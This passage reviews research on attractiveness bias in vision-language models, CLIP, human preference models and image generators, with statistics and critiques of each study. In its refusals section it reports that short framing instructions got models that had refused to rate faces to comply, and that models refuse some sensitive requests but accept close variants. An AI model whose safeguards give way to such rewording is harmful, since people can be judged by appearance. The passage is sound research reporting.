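The size of such effects can also change between versions of a model. The edits moved answers in Gemma 4 by only about 0.4 points for every point they moved them in Gemma 3, although the two models responded to much the same questions. Results from open models of 2024 or 2025 are not a reliable guide to how strongly a current commercial model will react.

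### Hiring choices and mental pictures

The closest thing to a controlled test on commercial models examined the effect of presentation. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026) gave nine leading VLMs pairs of pictures and asked them to choose one, for instance the better candidate for a job. The people were synthetic. An image generator altered each picture while keeping the person recognisable, changing details such as lighting, framing and background. In the simplest version, the generator received a single instruction to make the picture more appealing. In the more elaborate version, another AI model compared successive edits and suggested improvements until further changes stopped helping.

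Both versions significantly shifted the models' choices across the four kinds of task, which also included products, houses and hotels. The edited pictures also shifted human choices in online experiments with 154 people. The study therefore gives good evidence that a commercial model's preference between candidates can depend on the picture as well as the person in it, although a better-lit portrait is not the same as a more attractive face.

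Three of the same researchers also looked for the faces that commercial models associate with particular words. In *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) used an image generator with ten sliders, each of which changed one visible feature. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and the open model Qwen3-VL saw two faces that differed on one slider and chose the one that better fitted a word such as "trustworthy". The chosen face went into the next comparison, with a different slider moved, and so on for 2,000 choices. The method assumes that

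probability of choosing the new face = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ℓ(new) − ℓ(current))),

where ℓ is a hidden score for how well a face fits the word. Two equally good faces each have a 50% chance, and a clearly better one nearly always wins. Over thousands of choices, the faces that fit the word best therefore turn up most often, and together they give a picture of what the model associates with it.

The eight words for faces included "attractive", "trustworthy", "intelligent" and "hardworking". If the models favored the same slider positions for "attractive" and "trustworthy", that would suggest a halo, and would be more informative than a comparison of two photographs. It would not show whether attractiveness or some other feature common to both sets of faces was responsible. The researchers report that the method found both familiar biases and unexpected ones that did not appear when they asked the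 models directly.

*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) describes a plan to have leading commercial models repeat a hiring exercise that people had already completed. The researchers dropped the plan after a small trial with control pictures unrelated to the experiment. The models could say what was in the pictures when asked directly, but they did not consistently use them in their hiring judgements. Since the pictures did not vary in attractiveness, this is not evidence that commercial models lack a halo. It does expose a gap in the other experiments, most of which gave the model only a picture. A model that also has a candidate's qualifications may give the photograph less weight, or none.

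### Refusals

Commercial models sometimes refuse to judge faces. In pilot tests by Grandas and colleagues, some refused on the ground that rating people's looks can be harmful. The researchers then added two sentences of instructions, saying that the task was to rate faces on standard psychological scales and that the model should reply only with a number. After that, the models refused only 10 of 6,324 requests. All 10 refusals came from Claude and concerned the same three faces. Kramer had also needed to reword his prompts. Because such short instructions prevent most refusals, the safeguard will not stop a determined user, or a company that writes similar instructions into its own software.

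Open models also refuse to answer. *VISTA* (2026), an audit of six models, reports how often each one declined to answer questions about pictures of people from five ethnic groups. The commercial GPT-4o-mini refused less than 2% of the time in every group. Two open models refused far more often, Qwen2-VL in 35% to 51% of cases and Phi-3.5-Vision in 49% to 65%. Both were also tested in the seven-model experiment, where the forced choice may have hidden many cases in which they would otherwise have refused.

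A model can refuse one form of a request but accept another on the same subject. Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, asked image models from OpenAI and Google whether a person in a picture was gay or straight, and both consistently refused to say. When shown two people and asked which was more likely to be gay, they refused more than 90% of the time. But Google's model almost never refused to edit a face so that the person looked gay or straight, and OpenAI's refused only 17% to 30% of such requests, depending on the set of faces. OpenAI's model also sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected an identical request. These rates don't carry over to the halo, because sexual orientation is a more sensitive matter than friendliness or competence, but a model that refuses to state a judgement may still have associations that affect its output.

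Refusals can also distort a measurement of the halo. In *VISTA*, Qwen2-VL refused to answer questions about 51% of Asian people but only 35% of Black people. If a model tended to refuse when its answer would have been unflattering, and did so more often for unattractive faces, the remaining answers would make the halo look smaller than it is. Researchers can check for this by reporting the refusal rate at each level of attractiveness alongside the scores.

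## Where does the models' preference for attractive faces come from?

Models could learn a preference for attractive faces from the captions that accompany pictures on the web, or from people's choices between pictures. Captions are the more likely source of the halo in vision-language models. Models trained only on captioned pictures already partly agree with people about which faces look attractive, intelligent or trustworthy. Experiments on people's choices deal with attractiveness more directly, but the models in them score or produce pictures rather than describe anyone's character.

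### Learning from captions

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, is a method for matching pictures with text. Some chatbots use a CLIP network to process images. Grandas and colleagues describe the approach as the foundation of most commercial models, although the companies keep their designs secret.

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for pictures and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. The similarity *s* of a picture and a caption is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when both point the same way. During training, the model receives a batch of pictures with their captions and compares every picture with every caption. For picture *i*, it turns the similarities into probabilities:

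probability of caption *j* = e^(s(i,j)/τ) ÷ the sum of e^(s(i,k)/τ) over all captions *k*,

where τ controls how strongly the best match dominates. Training adjusts both networks to raise the probability of the true caption, and does the same in the other direction, from captions to pictures.

If words such as "friendly" accompany attractive faces more often than plain ones, the model will make fewer errors by placing those words closer to attractive faces, even though this procedure includes no explicit instruction about character.

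The captions are rarely careful descriptions. The non-profit organisation LAION compiled a collection of 5.86 billion pictures with text (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026, *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*). LAION took the links to the pictures and their alternative text, the short description that a web page can attach to an image, from an archive of public websites. Stock photographs and pictures of celebrities are prominent in such material, according to Grandas and colleagues. An agency selling a photograph of a professional model has a reason to caption it "confident businesswoman" but not "lazy businesswoman". Captions are therefore a plausible source of the halo, but confirming this would require a count of how they describe attractive and unattractive people.

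### Social judgements in CLIP

In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) tested whether CLIP makes social judgements similar to people's. They used 18,000 synthetic faces, independently varying age, gender, race, smile, lighting and head position. For each face, they measured how much more closely CLIP matched it with a phrase such as "a photo of a friendly person" than with "a photo of a person". They subtracted the neutral phrase's score because it was higher for some groups' faces than for others'.

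As a face went from a frown to a smile, CLIP matched it more closely with positive words and less closely with negative ones, much as a human judge would. Smiling changed the scores more than age did. This makes it more plausible that the beauty filter affected the seven models partly by making faces look more cheerful.

Race and gender also affected the scores. Of all the groups, Black women's faces matched words for competence least closely when they frowned and most closely when they smiled.

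The experiment did not test for a halo, because attractiveness was not one of the six features. Scores differed most between invented people of the same age, race and gender. Attractiveness may explain part of that variation, but so may any other difference between the faces. Hausladen and colleagues also tested only one version of CLIP, and some of its judgements differed from people's. For example, it rated older men as warmer than younger ones, but an earlier study of human judges found no such difference for White men.

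### Larger training sets

If models learn impressions from captions, those with more captions to learn from should agree better with people. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, examined this in 43 CLIP models. They used 1,004 synthetic faces that people had already rated on 34 attributes, with at least 30 raters per face. For trustworthiness, a model's score for a face was

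similarity to "a photo of someone who is trustworthy" − similarity to "a photo of someone who is devious".

The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between each model's scores and the average human ratings. For 27 of the models, they could compare three training set sizes, with nine models at each size. The table gives the average correlations for five of the attributes.

| Attribute | 80 million pairs | 407 million pairs | 2.3 billion pairs |
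|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Attractive | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Smart | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Outgoing | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

The models' agreement with people on attractiveness improved up to about 400 million training pairs and then levelled off. Agreement on trustworthiness stayed near zero until the largest training set. Wolfe and colleagues conclude that human-like impressions of traits that a face can't reveal emerge only with the most data. Their figures support this for trustworthiness but not for intelligence. The models already agreed moderately with people on intelligence at the middle training-set size, and agreed no more at the largest.

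How closely the models' ratings matched human ratings depended much less on the size of the training set than on how well people agreed with one another. In a regression across all 34 attributes, going from the smallest training set to the largest raised the correlation with human ratings by about 0.08 on average. An increase of 0.1 in the reliability of the human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was associated with a gain of 0.11. The number of model parameters made no detectable difference.

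The researchers' explanation is that a widely shared impression shows up more clearly in captions. This is reasonable, but part of the relationship is statistical. When people disagree about a trait, their average rating contains more noise, which limits how highly any model can correlate with it.

A halo also requires a link between attractiveness and the other attributes. Wolfe and colleagues calculated the correlations between all 34 attributes and found that the pattern in CLIP became more like the human pattern as the training set grew. In the model they examined most closely, trustworthiness was grouped with looking smart and happy, whereas for human raters it was grouped with looking cute. They discuss these broad groupings but not the link between attractiveness and trustworthiness, so their results make it likely that the models learned a halo from captions but don't demonstrate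 it.

The choice of web pages matters as well as their number. *Data Matters Most* compares two families of models that share CLIP's training method but learned from different collections of captioned pictures. A larger image network reduced gender bias in one family but increased both gender and racial bias in the other. The comparison doesn't cover attractiveness, but it suggests that the training method alone doesn't determine which biases a model learns.

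Wolfe and colleagues also found a hint that captions may not fully explain the preference in image generators. They asked Stable Diffusion XL-Turbo, which uses CLIP to process its prompts, for portraits of "attractive" and "ugly" people, and did the same for the other attributes. They then tested how well a classifier based on human ratings could identify the pictures. On a scale where 1 is perfect, attractiveness scored 0.98, the highest of the 34 attributes, and trustworthiness scored 0.12, the lowest. In the CLIP models, attractiveness ranked only 16th for agreement with people.

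The researchers suggest, as a possible explanation, that developers often give image generators extra training to suit users' tastes. An older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, fits this explanation poorly, because it scored only 0.65 for attractiveness even though its developers had fine-tuned it on pictures selected for their aesthetic appeal.

### People's choices between pictures

Developers of image generators ask people to choose between pictures and collect many of these choices. They use the choices to rank generators on public leaderboards and to train human preference models, which predict which picture people will prefer. A developer can then adjust a generator until its pictures score well with a preference model. If people choose pictures partly because the faces are attractive, this bias could enter the rankings, the preference models and the generators.

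*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) tested this on 47 people. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. The researchers described all the faces as AI-generated, but two in every set were real photographs of celebrities. They asked some participants to rank the pictures by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, participants rated each face for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity on a scale from 0 to 100.

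The main test used only the two real photographs in each set, so that flaws in the generated pictures could not affect the result. For each participant, the researchers averaged the difference in attractiveness between the photograph ranked higher and the one ranked lower. People tended to favour the face they found more attractive, both when judging quality (*p* = 0.0018) and when judging by taste (*p* = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger among those judging by taste (*p* = 0.028). People also tended to rank faces higher when they found them trustworthy, but the evidence was weaker.

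Participants rated the faces for attractiveness after ranking them, so ranking a picture highly may have led them to rate the face more generously. The photographs may also have differed in quality. None was labelled "blurry", but good lighting can improve both a picture and the looks of the person in it, and it is reasonable to rank a well-lit portrait higher for quality. A stricter test would change only the face and keep the lighting, focus and background the same.

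Mannering and colleagues call their result an attractiveness halo effect, but "attractiveness bias" is more precise, because the participants attributed quality to the picture rather than good character to the person.

### The simulated leaderboard

To find out whether this bias could change a leaderboard, the researchers turned the rankings into contests between real and generated pictures. They used Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess. Before each contest, the formula gives a side's expected result:

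expected result = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400)).

After it, the side's new rating is

old rating + 64 × (actual result − expected result),

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Both sides started at 1500, so the winner of the first contest gained 32 points and the loser lost 32. The researchers ran the contests 10,000 times in random order and averaged the final ratings.

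They first paired the less attractive real faces (average attractiveness score 34.1) with the more attractive generated ones (67.9). They then paired more attractive real faces (63.5) with less attractive generated ones (53.7).

| Instruction to participants | Generated faces more attractive by 33.8 | Real faces more attractive by 9.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by quality | Generated ahead by 117 | Generated ahead by 3 |
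| Rank by aesthetic preference | Generated ahead by 131 | Real ahead by 24 |
| All participants | Generated ahead by 124 | Real ahead by 12 |

A lead of 124 points corresponds to winning about 67% of contests, and a lead of 12 points to winning about 52%. The reverse test wasn't equivalent to the original, though, because its gap in attractiveness was less than a third as large. The averages imply that participants rated the generated faces about 61 for attractiveness overall and the real ones about 49, so choosing the most attractive real faces and the least attractive generated ones could not produce an equally wide gap.

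The smaller gap may not explain everything. A straight line through the two overall results would put generated pictures about 19 points ahead at equal attractiveness. Two results are too few to establish that lead, but participants who ranked by quality placed the generated pictures level with the real ones even when the real faces were more attractive. Something about the generated pictures besides attractiveness may have appealed to them.

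Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed these match-ups and did not measure distortion in an existing leaderboard. The published standard errors, about 0.6 points, also understate the uncertainty in the ratings, because they measure only how much the ratings varied with the order of the contests, not the variation to expect from another 47 people.

### Preference models

The researchers then looked for the same bias in five human preference models. They took 100 photographs of celebrities and used an image-editing model to change one of 40 attributes at a time, such as hair colour, age or attractiveness. They made each edit at four strengths, which gave 100 × 40 × 4 = 16,000 pictures. They then calculated the correlation *r* between edit strength and each model's score for the picture. They included CLIP and the LAION aesthetics predictor, which scores how pleasing a picture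 looks, as controls.

| Model | Strongest correlate | *r* | *r* for attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Attractiveness | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| PickScore | Attractiveness | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | Attractiveness | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| MPS | Attractiveness | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | Narrow eyes | −0.39 | 0.30 |
| LAION aesthetics predictor (control) | Blond hair | 0.37 | Not in the top five |
| CLIP (control) | Heavy make-up | −0.33 | Not in the top five |

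Attractiveness was the strongest correlate in four of the five preference models, although in MPS the correlation for a pointy nose was the same to two decimal places. The exception, ImageReward, was trained on the judgments of people told to consider a picture's fidelity, its harmlessness and how well it matched its prompt. The other developers' instructions put more weight on personal taste. This fits the difference between the two instructions in the ranking experiment, but the models also differ in other ways.

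Attractiveness had an advantage over the other attributes in this comparison because an edit that makes a face more attractive may also make it younger, slimmer or more feminine, and so combine several features that the models favour individually. PickScore, for instance, gave higher scores to younger faces (*r* = 0.56). Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that the edits could also have changed the quality of the picture.

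They therefore checked HPSv3, the only one of the five trained partly on real photographs, on two collections of unedited portraits. Its scores correlated with people's judgements of attractiveness at 0.35 in both. This relationship is weaker, accounting for about 12% of the variation in scores, but the editing software cannot have caused it. Attractiveness was also the best predictor of HPSv3's scores among the 40 attributes. In a regression that drops weak predictors as a penalty increases, attractiveness remained until the penalty reached 0.63, while the next strongest predictor, wearing a hat, dropped out at 0.25.

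CLIP is a useful control because developers built several of the preference models by training CLIP further on people's choices. But the comparison was unlikely to reveal a preference for attractive faces, because the researchers measured how well each picture matched "a photo of a face", and an unattractive face matches that caption as well as an attractive one. CLIP could therefore give attractive faces no higher scores here even though, as Wolfe and colleagues found, it encodes impressions of who is attractive.

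### Taste in the LAION aesthetics predictor

The LAION aesthetics predictor is a less suitable control because it learned from human ratings. Mannering and colleagues included it as a model that hadn't, but Taylor and colleagues traced its history and found that it was trained on scores of 1 to 10 that people had given to pictures. About 60% of the pictures came from a photography competition website, and most of the rest were AI-generated images rated by enthusiasts. LAION's founder made the main design choices according to his own taste. The predictor shows that learning from human ratings doesn't always make attractiveness the main influence on a model's scores, perhaps because competition voters were judging skyscapes and other subjects as well as faces.

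The predictor matters in its own right because Stability AI trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on pictures that LAION had selected with it. Taylor and colleagues examined about 1.2 billion pictures that it had scored at least 4.5, and compared their captions with those of the roughly 625,000 that scored 6.5 or more. For each word, they calculated

log(share of high-scoring captions with the word ÷ share of all captions with the word).

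A positive value means that the word appears more often in the captions of high-scoring pictures than chance would predict. Of the identity-group words tested, "woman" and "women" had the highest value. Words for men and for LGBTQ+ people had negative values, so a filter at 6.5 disproportionately removes pictures with those words in their captions. Still, "woman" or "women" appeared in only 15,706 (about 2.5%) of the high-scoring captions.

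This is evidence of a bias towards pictures of women, not towards attractive faces. The predictor may respond to the style of fashion and portrait photography, in which women may appear more often. However, the editing experiment gives some support for a link with femininity. Blond hair, earrings and arched eyebrows raised the predictor's scores, while a moustache lowered them. Mannering and colleagues saw no clear pattern in what raised the scores, but all four effects fit a preference for faces that look like women's.

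### Image generators before and after preference training

Training an image generator to raise a preference score can show whether doing so also makes its faces more attractive, which a correlation between the score and attractiveness can't. Mannering and colleagues trained two generators this way, using a different preference model for each. After each of three rounds of training, they produced 5,000 pictures and had a separate model estimate how attractive the faces were. The average estimate rose for both generators. The training also removed visible flaws from some pictures, so part of the increase may come from better rendering.

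They also prompted three generators with "a photo of an unattractive face" and then adjusted each picture's starting noise over 20 steps to raise its score from HPSv2.1, a preference model meant to reward pictures that match their prompts. Raising the score made the faces more attractive despite the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 in PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 in SDXL-Turbo.

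In a smaller run of 300 pictures, a classifier judged that 61 faces had changed from male to female and 3 from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. Youth and femininity may therefore explain much of the gain in attractiveness, just as they complicate the beauty-filter results.

These experiments are stronger evidence than the correlations because the researchers changed the generator or the starting noise themselves and compared the results with the originals. The experiments also concern a common practice, preference training. Of 18 openly available generators on a prominent leaderboard in August 2026, 10 had undergone some form of it, 3 had not, and the documentation for the other 5 was unclear.

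### From pictures to character

People's taste in pictures can thus affect how models score faces and which faces they produce. But a VLM that calls a stranger honest is judging the person, and a preference for attractive pictures need not make such judgements flattering. Also, in preference training for chatbots, people usually compare written answers rather than portraits.

Such training may still make models more agreeable, which Grandas and colleagues suggested as an explanation for the high beauty scores. They cite a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which language models assessed research papers and never gave the lowest score. But scoring everyone more generously would not produce a halo, because adding one point to everybody's honesty score leaves the gap between attractive and unattractive people unchanged. To create or widen that gap, the people comparing answers would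 have to reward flattering descriptions more often when the person in the picture was attractive.

To test whether preference training contributes to the halo, researchers could ask one VLM about the same portraits, with and without a beauty filter, before and after that training. If the halo was present before, it must have begun elsewhere. Captions would be a likely source, but the language model inside the VLM may also have learned to associate beauty with goodness from ordinary text. If the halo grew after the training, people's choices would have contributed to it. The before-and-after comparisons by Mannering and colleagues can't answer this question because they measured the faces that image generators produce, not a VLM's judgments of a person's character.

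## Do image generators produce faces more attractive than real ones?

Image generators do produce more attractive faces on average. In the largest comparison so far, volunteers judged that faces from all 23 generators tested were more attractive than photographs of real people. The size of the difference depends heavily on which photographs are used, and automated measures disagree with people about several of the newest generators. Generators may also draw better-looking people when the prompt mentions a good character trait, but the evidence comes from only two versions of Stable Diffusion, and no people rated those faces.

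### Portraits of doctors, cooks and shop workers

The comparison comes from *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, in which AJ Alvero and colleagues gave the same prompts to 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026. A typical prompt asked for an image of a Korean female lawyer facing the camera with her full face visible. No prompt mentioned attractiveness. The researchers combined 14 racial, ethnic and national labels with two sexes and eight occupations and requested five images of each combination, or 1,120 per generator. Further prompts left out one of the three terms, bringing the total across all generators to 51,300 faces.

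For real people, they used 94,249 photographs from six research collections. Face-detection software found a usable face in 89,435 of them.

Three neural networks then scored every face for attractiveness. The first, which the researchers call SCUT after its training data, learned from the ratings that observers in China gave to Asian and White faces. The second, MEBeauty, learned from a multi-ethnic collection. The third, CelebA/SwinFace, labels celebrity photographs with attributes such as "attractive". Its developers did not build it to rate beauty, so the researchers used it only as an extra check. For each generator and measure, they calculated

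*d* = (average generated score − average photographed score) ÷ pooled standard deviation.

Averaged over the 27 generators, *d* was 1.23 on SCUT, 0.94 on MEBeauty and 0.43 on CelebA/SwinFace. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a random generated face would outscore a random photograph about 81% of the time on SCUT, 75% on MEBeauty and 62% on CelebA/SwinFace. On SCUT and MEBeauty, 24 of the 27 generators scored significantly above the photographs. With about 1,900 pictures per generator, even a trivial gap would be statistically significant, so the effect sizes are more informative than the number of significant results.

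Alvero and colleagues also scored 14,917 profile photographs of professional fashion models. On average, the fashion models scored higher than the generated faces, by 0.85 standard deviations on SCUT and 0.60 on MEBeauty, but 23% of the generated faces outscored the median fashion model, as did 37% of the faces prompted as female. People did not rate the fashion photographs, so this comparison depends entirely on the accuracy of the automated measures.

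### What people thought of the faces

The researchers recruited 550 adults in the United States to rate 760 of the generated faces and 614 of the photographs from 1 to 7. Each picture received about 20 ratings. The raters saw only an oval containing the face, so hair, clothes and background could not influence them.

The photographs averaged 3.10, a normal score for ordinary portraits and close to the human average in the study by Grandas and colleagues. The 23 generators with at least ten rated pictures all averaged higher, by between 0.34 points (Stable Diffusion 3) and 2.06 points (GPT Image 1.5). All 23 differences remained significant after a correction for multiple testing. The beauty filter tested by Gulati and colleagues raised the scores of real portraits by 1.44 points on average, and eight of the generators scored above the photographs by more than that.

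Participants rated generated faces as more attractive than photographed ones for both sexes and in all six broad racial and ethnic categories the researchers compared. The difference did not depend on sexual attraction. Men attracted to women rated generated male faces 0.85 points higher than photographed ones, and women attracted to men rated generated female faces 1.37 points higher.

*Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, an experiment on memory for faces, also found that participants judged AI-generated faces more attractive than real ones. It cites an older study with the opposite result, but that study used computer-graphics faces, which looked less realistic.

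### Why people and software disagree about newer generators

According to the automated measures, the gap is closing. Successive versions from OpenAI and Midjourney scored closer to photographs, and three recent commercial generators showed no advantage. People's ratings show a different pattern. The table compares these ratings with the average *d* of the three automated measures for ten of the generators.

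| Generator | Automated gap (standard deviations) | Human-rated gap (points out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1.15 | 2.06 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.65 | 1.81 |
| Midjourney v6 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Midjourney v7 | 0.77 | 1.57 |
| Midjourney v8 | 0.36 | 1.62 |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | −0.01 | 0.62 |
| Grok Image (xAI) | −0.22 | 0.59 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | −0.52 | 0.37 |
| PixArt-Sigma | 1.50 | 0.50 |
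| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1.02 | 0.34 |

Between Midjourney v6 and v8, the attractiveness gap between generated and real faces fell by more than half when measured by software but grew when rated by people. By contrast, PixArt-Sigma and Stable Diffusion 3 did well on the automated measures but barely impressed the volunteers. Across all 23 generators, the published averages for software and human ratings correlate at only about 0.27, so the software is a poor guide even to which generator makes the most attractive faces.

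Alvero and colleagues rightly rely on the human ratings for any claim about how attractive people find the faces, because the automated measures are only predictions of such ratings, and moderately successful ones. Across individual pictures, their scores correlated with the volunteers' at 0.48 to 0.61, accounting for 23% to 37% of the variation. SCUT, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the main measure, fell just short of the 0.50 they required of it. They suggest that software trained on real photographs may fail to detect whatever makes newer synthetic faces appealing, but they did not test this.

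The automated and human-rated gaps may disagree partly because they are based on different images. The automated gaps use about 1,900 pictures per generator and the full set of photographs. The human-rated gaps use 19 to 59 pictures per generator, cropped more tightly, and 614 photographs. With so few pictures, the difference between GPT Image 1.5 and GPT Image 2 could easily be due to chance, although the positive gap for each generator is unlikely to be.

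The human ratings have a weakness too, because raters can't easily separate a beautiful face from a flattering picture of it. The oval crop removed clothes and background but kept make-up, lighting, skin texture and expression. Most generated portraits may simply look well photographed.

### The choice of photographs

If generated faces resemble studio portraits, comparing them with snapshots is unfair. FairFace supplied 78% of the photographs, so the overall result mostly reflects how generated faces compare with those in FairFace. Alvero and colleagues therefore repeated the automated comparison separately for each source of photographs.

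| Photographs compared | *d* on SCUT | *d* on MEBeauty | *d* on CelebA/SwinFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 1.37 | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| IdenProf | 1.82 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Chicago Face Database | 1.98 | 1.08 | 0.39 |
| Face Research Lab London Set | 1.52 | 0.70 | −0.22 |
| SCUT-FBP5500 | 0.48 | 0.18 | −0.98 |
| MEBeauty | 0.06 | 0.02 | −0.78 |

The Chicago and London collections consist of standardised portraits whose subjects face the camera in even light, as the people in the generated pictures usually do. The gap on SCUT and MEBeauty was still large, so bad angles or poor lighting in the real photographs can't explain it. But the real portraits are plain, whereas a generated lawyer may be smiling and wearing make-up.

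The last two rows weaken the main finding considerably. Against the photographs in the MEBeauty collection, generated faces had no detectable advantage on the two main measures and a clear disadvantage on the third. SCUT and MEBeauty give positive averages against all six sources, as the researchers point out, but three of those twelve averages are too small to distinguish from zero. Other researchers assembled the SCUT-FBP5500 and MEBeauty collections to train software that predicts beauty, so these collections probably contain more good-looking people, or more flattering pictures, than an ordinary sample.

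Generated faces are therefore more attractive than everyday photographs and plain research portraits, but on these measures only about as attractive as the photographs that researchers gather to study beauty. The closest match would be professional portraits of ordinary people, such as those on company staff pages, but none of the six collections is of this kind. The volunteers' ratings also depend on the choice of photographs, because they too compare generated faces with a single mixed pool.

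A smaller comparison shows that the advantage predates today's generators. Faces from StyleGAN2, an early GAN, scored higher than FFHQ, a curated set of real photographs, by 0.45 standard deviations on SCUT and 0.39 on MEBeauty. Faces from the 27 newer generators scored another 0.86 and 0.52 higher than StyleGAN2's. However, the StyleGAN2 sample had only 211 faces, and CelebA/SwinFace scored them above those from the newer generators.

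Preference training could have caused the increase, since Mannering and colleagues showed that it can make a generator's faces more attractive. The comparison of 27 generators can't confirm this, because the generators also differ in their training data, filtering and design.

### Race and nationality in the prompt

The generators made some groups more attractive than others. Faces prompted as Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian scored lowest on all three automated measures, with Nigerian faces last. White faces scored highest on SCUT, and Korean faces scored highest on MEBeauty. On both of these measures, White faces scored above Black and Nigerian faces in all 27 generators.

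National labels also lowered scores. Nigerian faces scored below Black ones, Mexican faces below Hispanic or Latino ones, and Indian faces below South Asian ones. This suggests that a generator has separate associations for each label and does not treat a Nigerian simply as an example of a Black person.

Alvero and colleagues checked whether the measurement software, rather than the image generators, favoured White faces. They applied the same measures to photographs of real people and found a much smaller difference between White and Black faces than in generated images.

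| Measure | White–Black gap, photographs | White–Black gap, generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| SCUT | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| MEBeauty | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| CelebA/SwinFace | 0.03 | 0.17 |

They then compared each group's generated faces with photographs of the same group. Suppose a measure adds a fixed bonus to every White face. The bonus appears in both the generated and the photographed scores, so it cancels out of

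(generated White − photographed White) − (generated Black − photographed Black).

Generated faces scored higher than real ones on all three measures, by 0.73, 0.69 and 0.46 in standardised units. The difference was larger for White faces than for Black faces.

The two checks are the same apart from their units, because the formula can be rearranged into the generated gap minus the photographed gap, which is the difference between the table's two columns. The check still shows that a fixed bonus can't explain the whole generated gap. It might explain a good part, since the photographs already show a gap about 40% as large on SCUT and half as large on MEBeauty.

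The researchers acknowledge that the check cannot detect a measure that responds too weakly when a Black face becomes more attractive. This is a serious concern for SCUT, which was trained only on Asian and White faces. MEBeauty, which had more varied training data, shows the same pattern, but the three measures agreed with one another least about Black faces, with correlations of only 0.23 to 0.41. The finding that generators put Black faces near the bottom is well supported, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

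The researchers also tested whether visible features could explain the difference. They adjusted the scores for apparent age, skin lightness, facial fat and blur, and then for 38 further attributes such as hairstyle, make-up and facial hair. After both adjustments, 77% of the White–Black gap remained on SCUT and 99% on MEBeauty. The gap disappeared on CelebA/SwinFace, but there the same network supplied both the attractiveness score and the 38 attributes, so the adjustment may have removed attractiveness itself.

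### Character words in the prompt

To show a halo, a generator has to draw a more attractive person when asked for a trustworthy one; making most people good-looking isn't enough. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2025), in *When Algorithms Play Favorites*, tested this with 13,200 faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1. The prompts took the form "Front photo of a [attribute] [race] [gender]". The attributes were intelligent, trustworthy, sociable, happy and attractive, and their opposites. The researchers made 200 pictures for every combination of attribute, race (Asian, Black or White) and gender, and another 200 for each pairing of race and gender with no attribute.

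The researchers converted each picture into a CLIP embedding and averaged the embeddings for each type of prompt. The averages for good traits tended to lie closer to the "attractive" faces, and those for bad traits closer to the "unattractive" ones. The pattern was strongest for Asian and Black women and weak or reversed for White women.

The larger follow-up, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, added 13,200 faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a finer measure. For each attribute and group, the researchers calculated

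*L* = average distance to the "unattractive" faces − average distance to the "attractive" faces,

using every possible pair of pictures. A positive *L* means that the faces resemble the generator's idea of an attractive person more than its idea of an unattractive one. To avoid relying on CLIP alone, they repeated the calculation with ArcFace, a network trained to recognise individual faces.

In his thesis, Gulati gives the values for Stable Diffusion 2.1. The table shows some of those for CLIP.

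| Prompt | Asian men | Black men | White men | Asian women | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 0.96 | 0.66 | −0.07 | 1.33 | 0.33 | −0.36 |
| Untrustworthy | −1.01 | −0.31 | −0.90 | −1.34 | −0.67 | −2.07 |
| Intelligent | 0.63 | 0.36 | −0.44 | 0.62 | 0.08 | −0.66 |
| Unintelligent | −1.29 | −0.65 | −0.99 | −1.63 | −0.74 | −1.49 |
| No trait | 0.08 | 0.00 | −0.62 | 0.28 | −0.32 | −0.87 |

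White faces also show the link between character and beauty, even though "trustworthy" and "intelligent" have negative values for them. White faces with no trait in the prompt already lay closer to the "unattractive" ones. Compared with these no-trait faces, "trustworthy" moved White women towards the attractive faces by about 0.5, and "untrustworthy" moved them away by 1.2. The link is present in all six groups when measured against no-trait faces. However, the follow-up's claim that good traits lie closer to "attractive" faces in every group is too strong for Stable Diffusion 2.1, given the negative values for White faces.

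ArcFace gave broadly similar results for the other groups. The thesis's ArcFace figures for White men are unusable because seven of the nine are identical to the CLIP figures for White women, apparently through a copying error.

The statistical tests overstate how certain the results are. Two sets of 200 pictures give 40,000 distances, and each picture contributes to 200 of them, so the distances are far from independent. Almost any difference would count as significant. The consistent direction of the differences across traits and groups is better evidence than the *p*-values.

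*L* also compares the generator's faces only with one another. "Trustworthy" and "attractive" are both flattering words, so either could make the generator draw a smiling, well-lit person. Negative traits raise the same problem, since Doh and colleagues observed that most faces prompted with them looked older, had neutral or downturned expressions and, particularly among Asian women, wore no make-up. A beauty filter has a similar mixture of effects.

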